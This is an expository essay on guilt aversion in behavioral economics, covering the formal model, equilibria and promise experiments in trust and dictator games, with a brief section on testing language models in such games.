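# Guilt aversion as a model for cooperative behavior in language model agents

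## What is guilt aversion, and which games is it tested in?

Guilt aversion is a theory from economics that people give up money to benefit strangers because they dislike giving someone less than they believe that person expected. Economists mostly test it on people who meet once, anonymously, and so have no reputation to protect. Researchers now put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in the same situations, which raises the question of whether a theory of human guilt can explain cooperation in software or help produce it.

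*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) gives a good example, a game that two strangers play for real money. The trustor moves first. She can stay out, in which case each player gets 5 dollars, or go in and leave the outcome to the trustee. He can then keep 14 dollars and leave her nothing, or take 10 dollars and have the experimenter roll a die for her. The roll pays her 12 dollars five times out of six and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10 dollars. If she ends up with nothing, she cannot tell whether he kept the 14 dollars or she lost the roll. Suppose he sent her a note beforehand saying he would choose the roll, and he is sure she believed it.

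If he cares only about his own money, he keeps the 14 and the note changes nothing. A guilt-averse trustee also cares about giving her less than he thinks she expects. She expected about 10 dollars, so she gets about 10 less than that if he keeps everything. Sharing costs him 4, and he shares if letting her down by 10 bothers him more than losing 4. If he thought she expected almost nothing, keeping the money would bother him much less, even though it would leave her just as poor.

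*Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) starts from the work of Roy Baumeister and two other psychologists, who argued in 1994 that people feel guilty for hurting their partners and for failing to live up to their expectations. Economists use a narrower notion of guilt than the everyday one. *Trust and Guilt Aversion* (Battigalli, 2025) points out that psychologists mostly study what people do once they feel guilty, such as making amends, whereas economists study what people do to avoid the feeling, as when a trustee shares and so never feels guilty.

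### The games

Most of the evidence comes from a few simple games. Players usually meet once and anonymously, because this rules out reputation and future favors as reasons to be generous (Fehr and Charness, 2024, *Social Preferences*).

The **trust game** has many versions, and the one above is among the simplest. In the version that Fehr and Charness describe, both players start with the same sum. The trustor sends any part of hers to the trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. A self-interested trustee returns nothing. A self-interested trustor foresees this and sends nothing, so both miss a gain they could have shared. Battigalli also uses a stripped-down version without the die: 5 dollars each if the trustor stays out, 10 each if the trustee shares, and 14 for him and nothing for her if he doesn't. (He gives the sums in euros.)

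In the **dictator game**, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient who has no move. If she is purely self-interested, she gives nothing. Tipping a taxi driver in a foreign country is similar. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) opens with the example of a traveler who will never see the driver again but gives him exactly what she believes he expects. The game is useful because the recipient has done nothing for the dictator, so she has no favor to return. But he has also given her no sign of what he expects, so she has to guess.

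In a **public-goods game**, each member of a group chooses how much to put into a common pot. Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally. Each token returns only half a token to the player who contributed it, so a self-interested player contributes nothing. All four finish with 20 tokens if nobody contributes, but with 40 if everyone contributes everything. Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggested public goods as a natural application of their theory in 2007. Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016) applied it to these games in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, and remarked that earlier studies had mainly used dictator games. A player in a group may let down several people at once, and those people may expect different things.

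In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 2. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (12 instead of 10 if the other cooperates, 5 instead of 2 if the other defects), so a self-interested player defects.

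If the lone defector gets 8 points instead of 12, the game becomes a **stag hunt**, where a selfish player does best by matching the other player's choice. Here she should cooperate if she thinks the other player is more than 60 percent likely to cooperate. People who cooperate more in a stag hunt when they expect cooperation may therefore be acting out of self-interest. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to care what anyone expects, so an effect of expectations there points to some other motive, though not necessarily guilt.

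### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief, written alpha, is what a player expects another player to do. If the trustor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the trustee will share, her alpha is 0.8, and once she goes in she expects 8 dollars on average. A second-order belief, written beta, is what a player believes another player expects. The trustee cannot see the trustor's alpha and may guess that it is 0.3, in which case his beta is 0.3 and he believes she expects only 3 dollars.

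Guilt aversion depends on the trustee's belief about what the trustor expects (beta), even when that belief is wrong, as his 0.3 is. If his guilt sensitivity (theta) is 0.6, a dollar of her disappointment bothers him as much as losing 60 cents of his own. At a beta of 0.3, keeping the money carries a guilt cost of 1.80 dollars, less than the 4 dollars he would lose by sharing, so he keeps it. At a beta of 0.8, the guilt cost is 4.80 dollars, so he shares. The payoffs and his guilt sensitivity are the same in both cases. Economists call a game in which utility depends on beliefs as well as outcomes a psychological game. In an ordinary game, beta would not affect the choice of a trustee making the last move, since he already knows what each option pays.

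Testing this requires a measure of beta, which Charness and Dufwenberg got by asking players directly. After everyone had chosen, they asked the trustors to guess what proportion of trustees had decided to roll, and asked the trustees to guess the average guess of the trustors who had gone in. Anyone within five percentage points of the right answer earned 5 dollars. Because the questions came last, they could not influence the choices. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, which is called the false consensus effect, so a trustee who has just decided to roll may assume that everybody expected it. A match between beta and behavior is therefore weaker evidence of guilt aversion than it looks.

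### Motives that are easy to confuse with guilt

A trustee might share for several reasons other than guilt. Stringhi (2024) notes in *Guilt and Fairness* that sharing also makes the payoffs more equal, so behavior alone rarely shows whether guilt or a taste for fairness motivated the trustee.

An altruist puts some positive weight on the other person's payoff. An inequality-averse person dislikes unequal payoffs, whether he is behind or ahead. In the trust game without the die, the two motives have the same effect because the trustee is never behind. An altruistic trustee shares if he puts more than about 29 percent of his total weight on the trustor's payoff, and an inequality-averse trustee shares if each dollar of being ahead bothers him at least as much as losing about 29 cents. In games where a player can fall behind, an altruist still wants to help, while an inequality-averse player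 might pay to reduce the other's payoff. Neither motive depends on beta, so telling either trustee that the trustor expected nothing doesn't change whether he shares.

Some economists use "guilt" to mean aversion to being ahead of others, which is different from aversion to letting them down. If the trustor expected nothing and got nothing while the trustee kept 14, he is far ahead of her but has not let her down. If both finish with 5 when she had expected 10, their payoffs are equal but she is still disappointed. The notation also overlaps. Fehr and Charness use beta for the weight on the other player's payoff when one is ahead, while in the guilt literature beta stands for second-order beliefs.

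Intentions-based reciprocity means returning kindness for kindness, with kindness judged by what the other player meant to do. Like guilt aversion, it depends on beliefs, but they have the opposite effect. A trustor who goes in fully expecting the trustee to keep everything means to give him 14 dollars at her own expense, which is very kind. If she is certain that he will share, she means to give him only 10 and to benefit herself. One of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's measures of kindness takes the payoff she thinks she is giving him and subtracts the average of the most and the least she could have given. By that measure, her kindness is 4.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. So when a trustee thinks the trustor expects more from him, he feels he owes her less if he is motivated by reciprocity, but more if he is guilt-averse. Charness and Dufwenberg note the awkward implication that,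 under reciprocity, a promise gives the person who made it a reason to break it once it is believed.

The remaining explanation is a dislike of lying. A trustee who promised to roll may do so because breaking his word feels bad, whatever anyone expected. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, argues that people do prefer to keep promises for their own sake. A dislike of lying can only matter where someone has said something, while guilt can arise without any communication. The two explanations also differ in poker. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) quote a player who says he never lies away from the table but treats lying about his cards as part of bluffing. Guilt aversion explains this well because nobody at the table expects the truth. A dislike of lying that is equally strong in every setting explains it poorly, unless it somehow stops applying during card games.

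It is harder to rule out that people share simply because they have absorbed a norm of sharing. Cartwright (2019), in *A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games*, found that the evidence up to then was consistent with guilt aversion but made it hard to distinguish from this kind of norm-following.

### How a language model plays

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. In instruction tuning, they then train it on examples of requests and good answers so that it does what users ask. A reasoning model is also trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Any of these stages could affect how a model plays. The pretraining text probably includes game theory textbooks and published accounts of these experiments, and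 instruction tuning may favor answers that sound considerate.

To use a model as a player, the experimenter describes the game in a prompt, asks for a choice and treats the reply as the move. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure in unusual detail in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They ran three small open models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, through hundreds of two-player games, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. The prompt describes a single round against an anonymous player, in which both players choose between A and B at the same time, and sets the value of each point at 10 euros. Nobody pays the euros, so a "self-interested" choice by a model means the one that earns the most for the role it is playing.

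The same prompt can produce different replies, so the researchers ran each game 20 times with each model and recorded how often it cooperated. Twenty replies from one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people answering. Cooperation also differed between models. On the games that people had also played, it averaged 40 percent for Llama, 57 percent for Qwen and 72 percent for Mistral.

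The wording of the prompts mattered a great deal. Terms such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led the models to recite familiar game theory, so the researchers removed them and assigned the labels A and B at random. The models also tended to play to beat the other side, even when this lost them points, until the researchers stated in the prompt that only a player's own points counted. Llama's choices looked close to random when the researchers asked for a one-letter answer, but came to resemble people's choices when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and had a second model discard replies with faulty logic. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the result describes a model together with a prompt and a filter, and a different prompt might have given a different "personality".

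Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked only for choices. A test of guilt aversion also has to measure beliefs, using separate questions such as how likely the other player thinks the model is to share. If the question comes before the choice in the same conversation, the answer becomes part of the model's context and may influence the choice. If it comes after, the model may report whatever belief fits the choice it has just made. Asking in a fresh conversation avoids both problems, but then the belief and the choice come from separate runs, and it is not clear that they belong to the same player.

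Guilt aversion raises two separate questions about language models. The first is whether they cooperate more when the other player seems to expect more, as guilt aversion requires. The second is whether developers could build in guilt aversion to make models cooperate more reliably. Training that penalizes letting others down might produce it in a model that shows no sign of it today. But even if a model already behaves this way, its guilt aversion might be a poor thing to rely on, since anyone could get more out of the model by claiming to expect more.

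## How does the theory turn other people's expectations into a motive?

In ordinary game theory, a player's utility depends only on how the game ends. That is enough to describe altruism or inequality aversion, but not guilt aversion, which also depends on what the other person expected.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the traveler tipping a taxi driver a utility equal to the money she has left, minus theta times the amount, if any, by which the tip falls short of what the driver expected. Suppose she has 50 dollars and her theta is 1.5. If she thinks he expects 8 dollars, tipping 5 gives her a utility of 40.5: the 45 dollars she has left, minus 1.5 times the 3-dollar shortfall. If she thinks he expects 3 dollars, the same tip gives her a utility of 45. An ordinary game can't represent this difference, because it assigns a single utility to tipping 5 dollars. When her theta is above 1, her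 best tip is whatever she thinks he expects, because the guilt from each dollar she withholds outweighs the dollar she keeps. When her theta is below 1, she gives nothing.

### From psychological games to a theory of guilt

*Psychological games and sequential rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced psychological games, in which a player's utility can depend on beliefs about what others will do, beliefs about what others believe, and so on to higher orders.

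Economists already had games in which beliefs matter because players don't know each other's abilities or tastes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, explain that those beliefs are about things that exist before the game starts, such as a worker's talent, so they are an input to the analysis. In a psychological game, the beliefs are about how people will play, which the analysis is supposed to work out. The modeler needs the utilities to predict how people will play, but can't fill in the utilities without knowing that first.

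The usual approach is to look for an equilibrium, a set of plans and beliefs in which all the beliefs are correct and nobody would do better with a different plan. The results can be strange. In one of the 1989 examples, a man chooses between a bold and a timid act while a friend looks on, and boldness is worthwhile only if the friend expects it. Let alpha be the probability the friend gives to boldness. Being bold is worth 2 − alpha to the man, and being timid is worth 3 − 3 × alpha. If the friend is sure he will be bold, he prefers to be bold (1 against 0). If the friend is sure he will be timid, he prefers to be timid (3 against 2). At an alpha of 0.5 he is indifferent, so that belief can be correct as well. The game therefore has three separate equilibria, even though only one person has a move. In an ordinary game with one active player, the equilibrium at 0.5 could not be isolated,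 because a player who was indifferent at one probability would be indifferent at all of them.

The 1989 framework was still too narrow to model guilt, because it let a player's utility depend only on beliefs he himself held before play began. A trustee learns something about the trustor when she chooses to trust him, and his guilt should depend on what he believes after that. The trustor's plans can matter too. Battigalli and Dufwenberg imagine a trustor who can destroy the gains from the game after the trustee shares them. If she plans to do that, she expects to end up with nothing, so a trustee who keeps everything doesn't let her down, even if she was certain he would share.

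They extended the framework to cover updated beliefs, other people's beliefs and other people's plans. Economists had meanwhile applied similar ideas to particular cases. Charness and Dufwenberg mention a 1994 model of remorse in corruption and a 2002 model of guilt in marriage. The 2007 paper *Guilt in Games* defined guilt for any finite game.

### The formula

Player i might feel guilty about letting down player j. Battigalli and Dufwenberg build i's utility in four steps.

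Before play starts, j has a plan of her own and first-order beliefs about what everyone else will do. Together these give her an expected payoff:

E = the sum, over every way the game could go, of the probability j gives it times the money she would get

Her disappointment is the amount by which her actual payoff falls short of this. If she gets more than she expected, it is zero:

D = max(0, E − actual payoff)

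Some of that disappointment may not be i's fault. To find the part he could have avoided, hold everyone else's choices and the luck of the draw fixed, and work out the smallest disappointment he could have left her with:

G = D − the smallest D that i could have brought about

His utility is then his own money minus his guilt:

utility of i = i's own payoff − theta × G

Since i can't see what j expected, he uses his second-order beliefs to estimate G and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

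The third step matters when luck is involved. Suppose a trustor is sure that the trustee will roll the die for her, so she expects 10 dollars on average. He rolls and loses, so she gets nothing and her disappointment is 10 dollars. But she would also have got nothing if he had kept the money, so the avoidable part of her disappointment is zero and he has nothing to feel guilty about.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg note that a simpler formula, which multiplies theta by the whole of D, leads to the same choices. The unavoidable part of D is the same whatever i does, so it can't affect which option he prefers. They keep the longer version, which they call simple guilt, because it makes no sense for i to feel guilty about what others did.

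### How much guilt does it take?

Charness and Dufwenberg's trustee either keeps 14 dollars or takes 10 and rolls the die. If he thinks the trustor puts a probability of beta on his rolling, he thinks she expects 10 × beta dollars. Keeping everything disappoints her by that amount, so it is worth

14 − 10 × theta × beta

to him. Rolling is worth 10. He therefore cooperates if theta times beta is at least 0.4 (at exactly 0.4 he is indifferent).

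| Beta: how likely he thinks she thinks it is that he will roll | What he thinks she expects | Theta he needs in order to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 dollars | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 dollars | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 8 dollars | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 dollars | 0.4 |

A trustee whose theta is below 0.4 keeps the money whatever he thinks she expects.

Charness and Dufwenberg stated this condition a year before the general definition appeared, and the two differ slightly. Under the 2007 formula, a trustee who keeps the money feels no guilt about the one time in six when the die would have left the other player with nothing. His expected guilt is therefore five-sixths as large, and theta times beta has to reach 0.48. In the version of the game without a die, the threshold is 0.4 under both formulas. The next few examples use that version because it is easier to work with.

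An experimenter can ask about beta but can't observe theta. To get a testable prediction, Charness and Dufwenberg assume that theta varies from person to person and is independent of beta. Trustees with a higher beta should then cooperate more often. The prediction is less certain if people prone to guilt also tend to have an unusually high or low beta.

### Promises and the decision to go in

Suppose a trustee has a theta of 0.5 and therefore needs a beta of at least 0.8 to share. At first he thinks the trustor gives him a 60 percent chance of sharing. The guilt from keeping the money would be equivalent to losing 3 dollars, which is less than the 4 dollars he would give up by sharing, so he plans to keep it. Then he promises to share. If he thinks this raises her estimate to 90 percent, the guilt rises to the equivalent of 4.50 dollars and he prefers to keep his word. If she can follow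 this reasoning, she has good reason to believe him, which in turn supports his belief that she believes him.

The promise motivates the trustee only by changing what he thinks the trustor expects. If he suspects that she ignored it, his motive doesn't change. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that guilt aversion doesn't guarantee that talking helps. A trustee who warned the trustor not to expect much, and thought she believed him, could keep the money with less guilt.

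The trustor can raise beta without saying anything, just by going in. If she stays out she gets 5 dollars, and if she goes in she expects 10 × alpha, so a trustor who cares only about money goes in only if alpha is at least 0.5. When the trustee sees her go in, he can infer that she expects at least 5 dollars. His beta is then at least 0.5, and the table shows that he shares if his theta is above 0.8. If she knows that his theta is that high, she can predict that he will share, so she goes in with full confidence, which raises beta further. Dufwenberg named this reasoning "psychological forward induction".

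A better outside option makes the signal stronger. If she gives up 7 dollars by going in, her alpha must be at least 0.7, and a theta of about 0.57 is enough.

### Why trust and distrust can both be self-fulfilling

Suppose the trustee's theta is 1 and everybody knows it. If the trustor is sure he will share, and he knows she is sure, keeping the money would gain him 4 but cause him 10 in guilt. He therefore shares, and she was right to go in. If she is instead sure he will keep everything, she stays out. If she went in anyway, he might think she had slipped and still believe she expected nothing. He would then feel no guilt and would keep the money, as she feared. Both situations are equilibria, with the same people and the same payoffs.

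There is also a third equilibrium. At a beta of 0.4 he is indifferent between sharing and keeping, so an alpha of 0.4 can be a correct belief, but it is too low for her to opt in. Battigalli and Dufwenberg find the same three equilibria in a trust game with slightly different payoffs, and call the third "insufficient trust".

Forward induction treats going in as a deliberate choice by someone who expects to gain from it, which rules out the two bad equilibria here, but only if theta is above 0.8. Between 0.4 and 0.8, a trustee who draws the right inference from her move might still either share or keep the money. At a theta of 0.6, for example, he shares if his beta is 0.7 and keeps the money if it is 0.6, and her going in is consistent with both values.

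Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved two general results in 2007, one discouraging for cooperation and one encouraging. The discouraging result applies to games in which everyone moves at once and chance plays no part. In these games, any equilibrium of definite choices among selfish players is also an equilibrium among guilt-averse players, however high their thetas are. Everyone gets what they expected in such an equilibrium, so nobody is disappointed. A player who switched to another choice would gain no money and would have no disappointment to reduce. So in a prisoner's dilemma, two extremely guilt-averse players who expect each other to defect will both defect.

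An outcome is efficient if any other outcome would leave at least one player worse off. If chance plays no part and theta is high enough, every efficient outcome can be reached in some equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that anyone who gains by departing from such an outcome must leave someone else with less than that person expected. Theta is high enough if it is above the largest possible ratio of one player's gain to another's loss. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma both players get 10 points if they cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 2. The defector gains 2 and the other player loses 8, so any theta above 0.25 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. In the trust game, the trustee gains 4 and the trustor loses 10, so the threshold is 0.4.

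So a high theta makes cooperation possible but guarantees neither cooperation nor a fair outcome. In the trust game, the outcome where the trustee gets 14 dollars and the trustor gets nothing is efficient, since the trustee would be worse off under any other. Suppose the trustor is also prone to guilt and both players expect this outcome. If she stayed out, she would gain 5 dollars but leave him 9 dollars short of what he expected. If her theta is above about 0.56, she goes in and lets him take everything.

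The model treats all expectations alike, reasonable or not. If the taxi driver expected all 50 of the traveler's dollars and she knew it, she would hand them over. Battigalli and Dufwenberg kept this assumption for simplicity but concede that it could be unrealistic, since a real traveler might find such a driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

### Guilt from blame

Some people may not mind letting others down so much as being seen to have meant it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this guilt from blame. To define it, they first work out how much i expected, before play began, to let j down by following his plan. At the end of the game, j uses whatever she has observed to estimate that amount. Her estimate measures how much she blames him:

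utility of i = i's own payoff − theta × j's estimate of how much i meant to let her down

To predict her estimate, player i needs a belief about what she thinks he believed she expected. That makes four layers of belief, two more than simple guilt requires.

If two players move at the same time and chance plays no part, the two kinds of guilt lead to the same pure-strategy equilibria, because each player can tell from her own payoff whether the other did what she expected. The equilibria can differ when a player can hide what he did. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game with the die, a trustor who was certain that the trustee would roll, and who ended up with nothing, would blame bad luck. A trustee who only minded blame could then keep the 14 dollars and escape blame entirely, so she would be wrong to be certain of him, however high his theta. Under simple guilt, he would still know what he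 had done, and a theta of 0.48 would be enough to stop him.

In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Cleo has 2 dollars, and Ann and Bob decide at the same time whether to steal from her. If only one of them steals, that person gets the 2 dollars, and if both steal, they get 1 dollar each. Either way, Cleo is left with nothing and sees only that her money is gone. Suppose everyone expects both Ann and Bob to be honest, and Ann and Bob each have a theta of 1.5 toward Cleo.

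With simple guilt, anyone who steals gains 2 dollars but lets Cleo down by 2, which produces guilt of 3, so neither Ann nor Bob steals. With guilt from blame, each person's guilt depends on how strongly Cleo suspects them. Two people both acting out of character is far less likely than one, so she concludes that there was a single thief, and the probabilities she gives to Ann and to Bob add up to 1. At least one of them therefore faces a suspicion of no more than 50 percent. For that person, stealing brings 2 dollars and guilt of at most 1.5 (half of the 3), so the gain exceeds the guilt.

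The same thing happens for any theta between 1 and 2. Below 1, even simple guilt is too weak to prevent theft. At 2 or above, fear of blame can also prevent it, if Cleo would suspect the two equally. But even simple guilt prevents theft only because Cleo expects to keep her money. If everyone expected both to steal, she would expect to keep nothing, and they could rob her without guilt.

### When guilt leads to worse outcomes

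In another of their examples, Ann chooses how Bob gets paid, with no money of her own at stake. The safe option gives him 5 dollars. The risky option gives him 12 dollars or nothing with equal probability, which averages 6. If Ann wanted to maximize Bob's average payoff, she would choose the risky option.

Suppose Bob expects her to gamble, and so expects 6 dollars. If she does, half the time he gets nothing and is 6 short. The other half he gets 12, but the extra money doesn't reduce her guilt over the bad case. His average disappointment is therefore 3. If she plays safe, he is always exactly 1 short, so his average disappointment is 1. Any theta above zero therefore makes her switch to the safe option. (These figures use the simpler formula with the whole of D. The avoidable parts are 2.5 and 0.5, which differ by the same amount.) She also prefers the safe option if Bob expects her to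 play safe. He then expects 5, so the safe option never disappoints him, while the gamble disappoints him by 2.5 on average.

So the gamble can't be an equilibrium, even though it pays Bob more on average and costs Ann nothing. Neither of the general results about equilibria holds here, because the game involves chance. The formula rules out the gamble because it counts shortfalls but not windfalls, which makes a guilt-averse person cautious with other people's money. Whether that's a flaw depends on how Bob feels about risk. If he dislikes it, he may be glad of Ann's caution, but the formula would make her just as cautious if he didn't mind it.

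### Several people to let down

In a group, a player can disappoint several people at once. The model handles this by adding up the guilt toward each of them:

utility of i = i's own payoff − the sum, over every other player j, of theta toward j × the avoidable disappointment of j

Theta can differ from one person to another, so a player might feel guiltier about a friend than about a stranger.

In the four-player public-goods game, each player starts with 20 tokens, and the pot is doubled and split equally. Players who expect everyone to contribute everything expect to finish with 40. A player who keeps his 20 tokens ends up with 50, a gain of 10, and leaves each of the other three with 30, which is 10 less than they expected. If his theta is the same toward all three, his guilt is 30 × theta, and he contributes if theta is above one third. If one of the three expects so little that he can't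 disappoint her, he feels guilt toward only the other two and needs a theta above one half to contribute.

Guilt is no more effective in larger groups, because there are more people to let down but each of them loses less. With ten players and a pot that still doubles, each token returns only 0.2 to each player. A player who keeps a token gains 0.8 and the other nine lose 1.8 in total, so theta has to be above 0.44. In very large groups the threshold approaches one half.

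Zero contributions remain an equilibrium in all of these games, because players who expect nothing from each other have nobody to disappoint. A group's behavior may therefore depend on anything that shifts expectations, including the game's description. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2011), in *The framing of games and the psychology of play*, varied the description of a one-shot public-goods game across four treatments. The wording changed what people expected of each other (first-order beliefs), what they thought others expected of them (second-order beliefs), and how much they gave. The paper also suggests a way to separate guilt aversion from reciprocity, since contributions should follow second-order beliefs under the former and first-order beliefs under the latter. A person may have both motives.

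The sum leaves out any pleasure in giving people more than they expected. Dhami and colleagues add this pleasure, which they call surprise-seeking, to their model of public goods. Surprise-seeking could lead a player to contribute more when others expect less, which is the opposite of guilt's effect.

### When nobody knows anyone else's theta

The equilibria above assume that everyone knows everyone's theta. Battigalli and Dufwenberg themselves called this "clearly farfetched" in 2007, and it can hardly be true of strangers in a laboratory. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2016) drop the assumption in *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*. In their game, each player gets 1 if the trustor stays out and 2 if the trustee shares. If the trustee keeps everything, he gets 4 and the trustor gets nothing. Keeping is worth 4 − 2 × theta × beta to the trustee, so he shares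 if theta × beta is above 1.

The 2014 working paper behind that article works through a simple case. Everyone knows that the trustor is selfish, but the trustee's theta might be either below 1 or above 2, and only he knows which. If it is below 1, he keeps the money whatever he believes. If it is above 2, he shares whenever his beta is at least 0.5, and since a selfish trustor goes in only if her alpha is at least 0.5, seeing her go in is enough to persuade him. Her alpha is then simply the probability that she gives to having met the guilt-prone kind of trustee. Optimists about strangers go in and pessimists stay out. (The equilibrium in which nobody trusts anybody also survives.)

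This version is more realistic than the one in which everyone knows theta. If everyone knows theta and neither player randomizes, the trustor is certain in equilibrium of what the trustee will do. Without that shared knowledge, players can hold intermediate beliefs and still be reasoning correctly. Attanasi and his coauthors cite a 2013 experiment in which researchers measured how much trustees' choices depended on beliefs and then revealed this to both players in each pair. Players' beliefs tended toward the extremes when they had this information and were mostly intermediate when they did not.

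When trustees' thetas cover the full range, those with a theta between 1 and 2 share only if their beta is high enough. This produces the correlation between beta and sharing that Charness and Dufwenberg looked for, as long as theta and beta are independent.

If trustors can feel guilty too, going in is no longer a reliable sign that a trustor expects the trustee to share. A trustee who expects her to go in, and who plans to keep everything, expects to get 4. If she stays out he gets 1, so she lets him down by 3. She may go in just to avoid this, even if she is sure that he will leave her with nothing. Attanasi and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which every guilt-prone trustor goes in for this reason and every trustee keeps the money.

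They suggest that this could explain why many trustees in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment had a beta below the level that forward induction requires. In the sessions without messages, 26 of 45 were below the required 0.5, and when the outside option was 7 dollars, 33 of 48 were below the required 0.7. These trustees may not have been reasoning badly. In the 7-dollar sessions without messages, the trustors who went in guessed on average that only 36 percent of trustees would roll, so they gave up a certain 7 dollars for an expected 3.60 or so. There were only 11 of them, but money alone can't explain their choice. Guilt toward the trustee is one possible reason, but so are altruism and a taste for gambling.

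Guilt-prone trustors also complicate the main test of the theory. Suppose guilt-prone trustees tend to assume that trustors are guilt-prone too. They will then think the trustor went in to avoid disappointing them rather than out of confidence, so their beta will be lower than that of other trustees. The trustees most likely to share out of guilt would be those who think the trustor expects the least. Beta and sharing might then correlate only weakly, even if guilt were the reason for the sharing.

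## Do people keep promises because others expect them to?

If guilt aversion explains why people keep promises, a promise works by changing what the trustee thinks the trustor expects. Charness and Dufwenberg tested this in 2006. Their results fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler idea that people dislike breaking their word. Later experiments have tried to separate the two explanations, with mixed results.

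### The original experiment

Charness and Dufwenberg designed their die game to resemble a business partnership with what economists call hidden action. An investor pays her partner a fixed wage but can't see how hard he works, so if the project fails, she can't tell whether he was lazy or unlucky.

The researchers ran 15 sessions with students in Santa Barbara. Each trustee chose between rolling the die and keeping the money without knowing whether his trustor had opted in. His choice counted only if she had, but this method gave the researchers a choice from every trustee. They also rolled a die for every trustee, so nobody in the room could work out who had kept the money.

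The five treatments, each with 42 to 49 pairs, differed in who could write a note to the other player before the game and in what both players got if the trustor stayed out.

| Payoff if the trustor stays out | Who could write | Trustors who went in | Trustees who cooperated | Pairs in which both did | Average beta of trustees who cooperated | Average beta of trustees who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
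| 5 dollars | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 5 dollars | Trustee | 74% | 67% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 5 dollars | Trustor | 67% | 39% | 26% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 7 dollars | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 7 dollars | Trustee | 47% | 49% | 31% | 0.67 | 0.37 |

When staying out paid 5 dollars, notes from trustees raised the trustees' cooperation rate from 44 to 67 percent, and the share of pairs in which both players cooperated from 20 to 50 percent. Notes from trustors didn't help.

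Guilt aversion predicts that trustees with a higher beta will cooperate more often, and the last two columns show this pattern in all five treatments. The measure of beta is rough, though, because each trustee guessed the average for all the trustors who went in, and a persuasive note might have raised only his own partner's expectations.

The researchers also sorted the notes by whether they contained a promise to roll. Seventy-nine percent of the trustees who made a promise cooperated, compared with 33 percent of those who could have made one but didn't. Among trustors, 79 percent went in after a promise and 37 percent without one. Some lost out because the trustee broke the promise, including one whose trustee kept the 14 dollars after writing "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word".

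Beliefs differed much less than behavior between trustees who promised and those who didn't, which weakens these figures' apparent support for guilt aversion. Trustees who promised had an average beta of 0.63, and the others had an average of 0.55. The researchers' model requires theta times beta to reach 0.4 for a trustee to cooperate, so a trustee needs a theta of about 0.73 at the lower beta and about 0.63 at the higher one. If everyone held the average belief for their group, nearly half of all trustees would need a theta between those two values to explain the 46-point gap in cooperation. This calculation is rough, since beliefs varied within each group and trustworthy people may have been more willing to promise. Still, it suggests that promises affected cooperation in some way besides raising beta.

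The sessions in which trustors wrote the notes support the same conclusion. Average beta across all trustees was about 0.58 in those sessions, compared with 0.46 when nobody could write, yet slightly fewer trustees cooperated when trustors wrote. When trustees wrote the notes, average beta was only a little higher, at 0.64, but far more trustees cooperated. Charness and Dufwenberg interpret these data differently. In a regression that compared trustees with the same beta, those who could write notes were not significantly more likely to cooperate than those who had received one. But with only 88 trustees, the regression could easily have missed a sizable difference.

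### Why did a better outside option reduce cooperation?

When trustors had to give up 7 dollars instead of 5 to enter the game, trustees' cooperation fell from 44 to 25 percent without notes, and from 67 to 49 percent with notes from trustees. Forward induction predicts the opposite for guilt-averse trustees, because a selfish trustor who gives up more to enter must expect more in return.

The prediction failed because trustees don't seem to have drawn the inference. Without notes, average beta was 0.46 when staying out paid 5 dollars and 0.44 when it paid 7. Perhaps this is because trustees had to imagine the trustor going in and never saw her do it. Since beliefs didn't rise, it makes sense that cooperation didn't either, but this doesn't explain why cooperation fell.

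Reciprocity may explain the drop. The trustee now gets 7 dollars if the trustor stays out, so she does him a smaller favor by going in. By the measure of kindness described earlier, a trustor who is certain that he will share shows a kindness of 1.5 instead of 2.5. The drop may also not be a real effect. It was barely significant without notes (p = 0.049) and not significant with them (p = 0.089), and the researchers ran the 7-dollar sessions later, with different students.

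### Switching partners after a promise

The main rival explanation is that people value keeping their word for its own sake. Vanberg calls this the commitment-based explanation and contrasts it with the expectation-based one. A trustee who hates breaking promises will cooperate more after making one. If he assumes that the trustor can predict this, he will also report a high beta, even though beta does not affect what he does.

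A person who breaks a promise may well feel guilty, as Vanberg points out. The disagreement is over whether the guilt comes from breaking the promise or from disappointing the other person. An ordinary experiment can't separate the two causes, because making a promise also raises the expectations of the person who hears it.

Vanberg found a way to separate them. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, play eight rounds of a dictator game, with a new partner each time. The dictator had the same choice as the trustee in the game with the die, but with payoffs in euros. Before each round, the students chatted in pairs by computer without knowing which of them would be the dictator, and most promised to roll if they were chosen.

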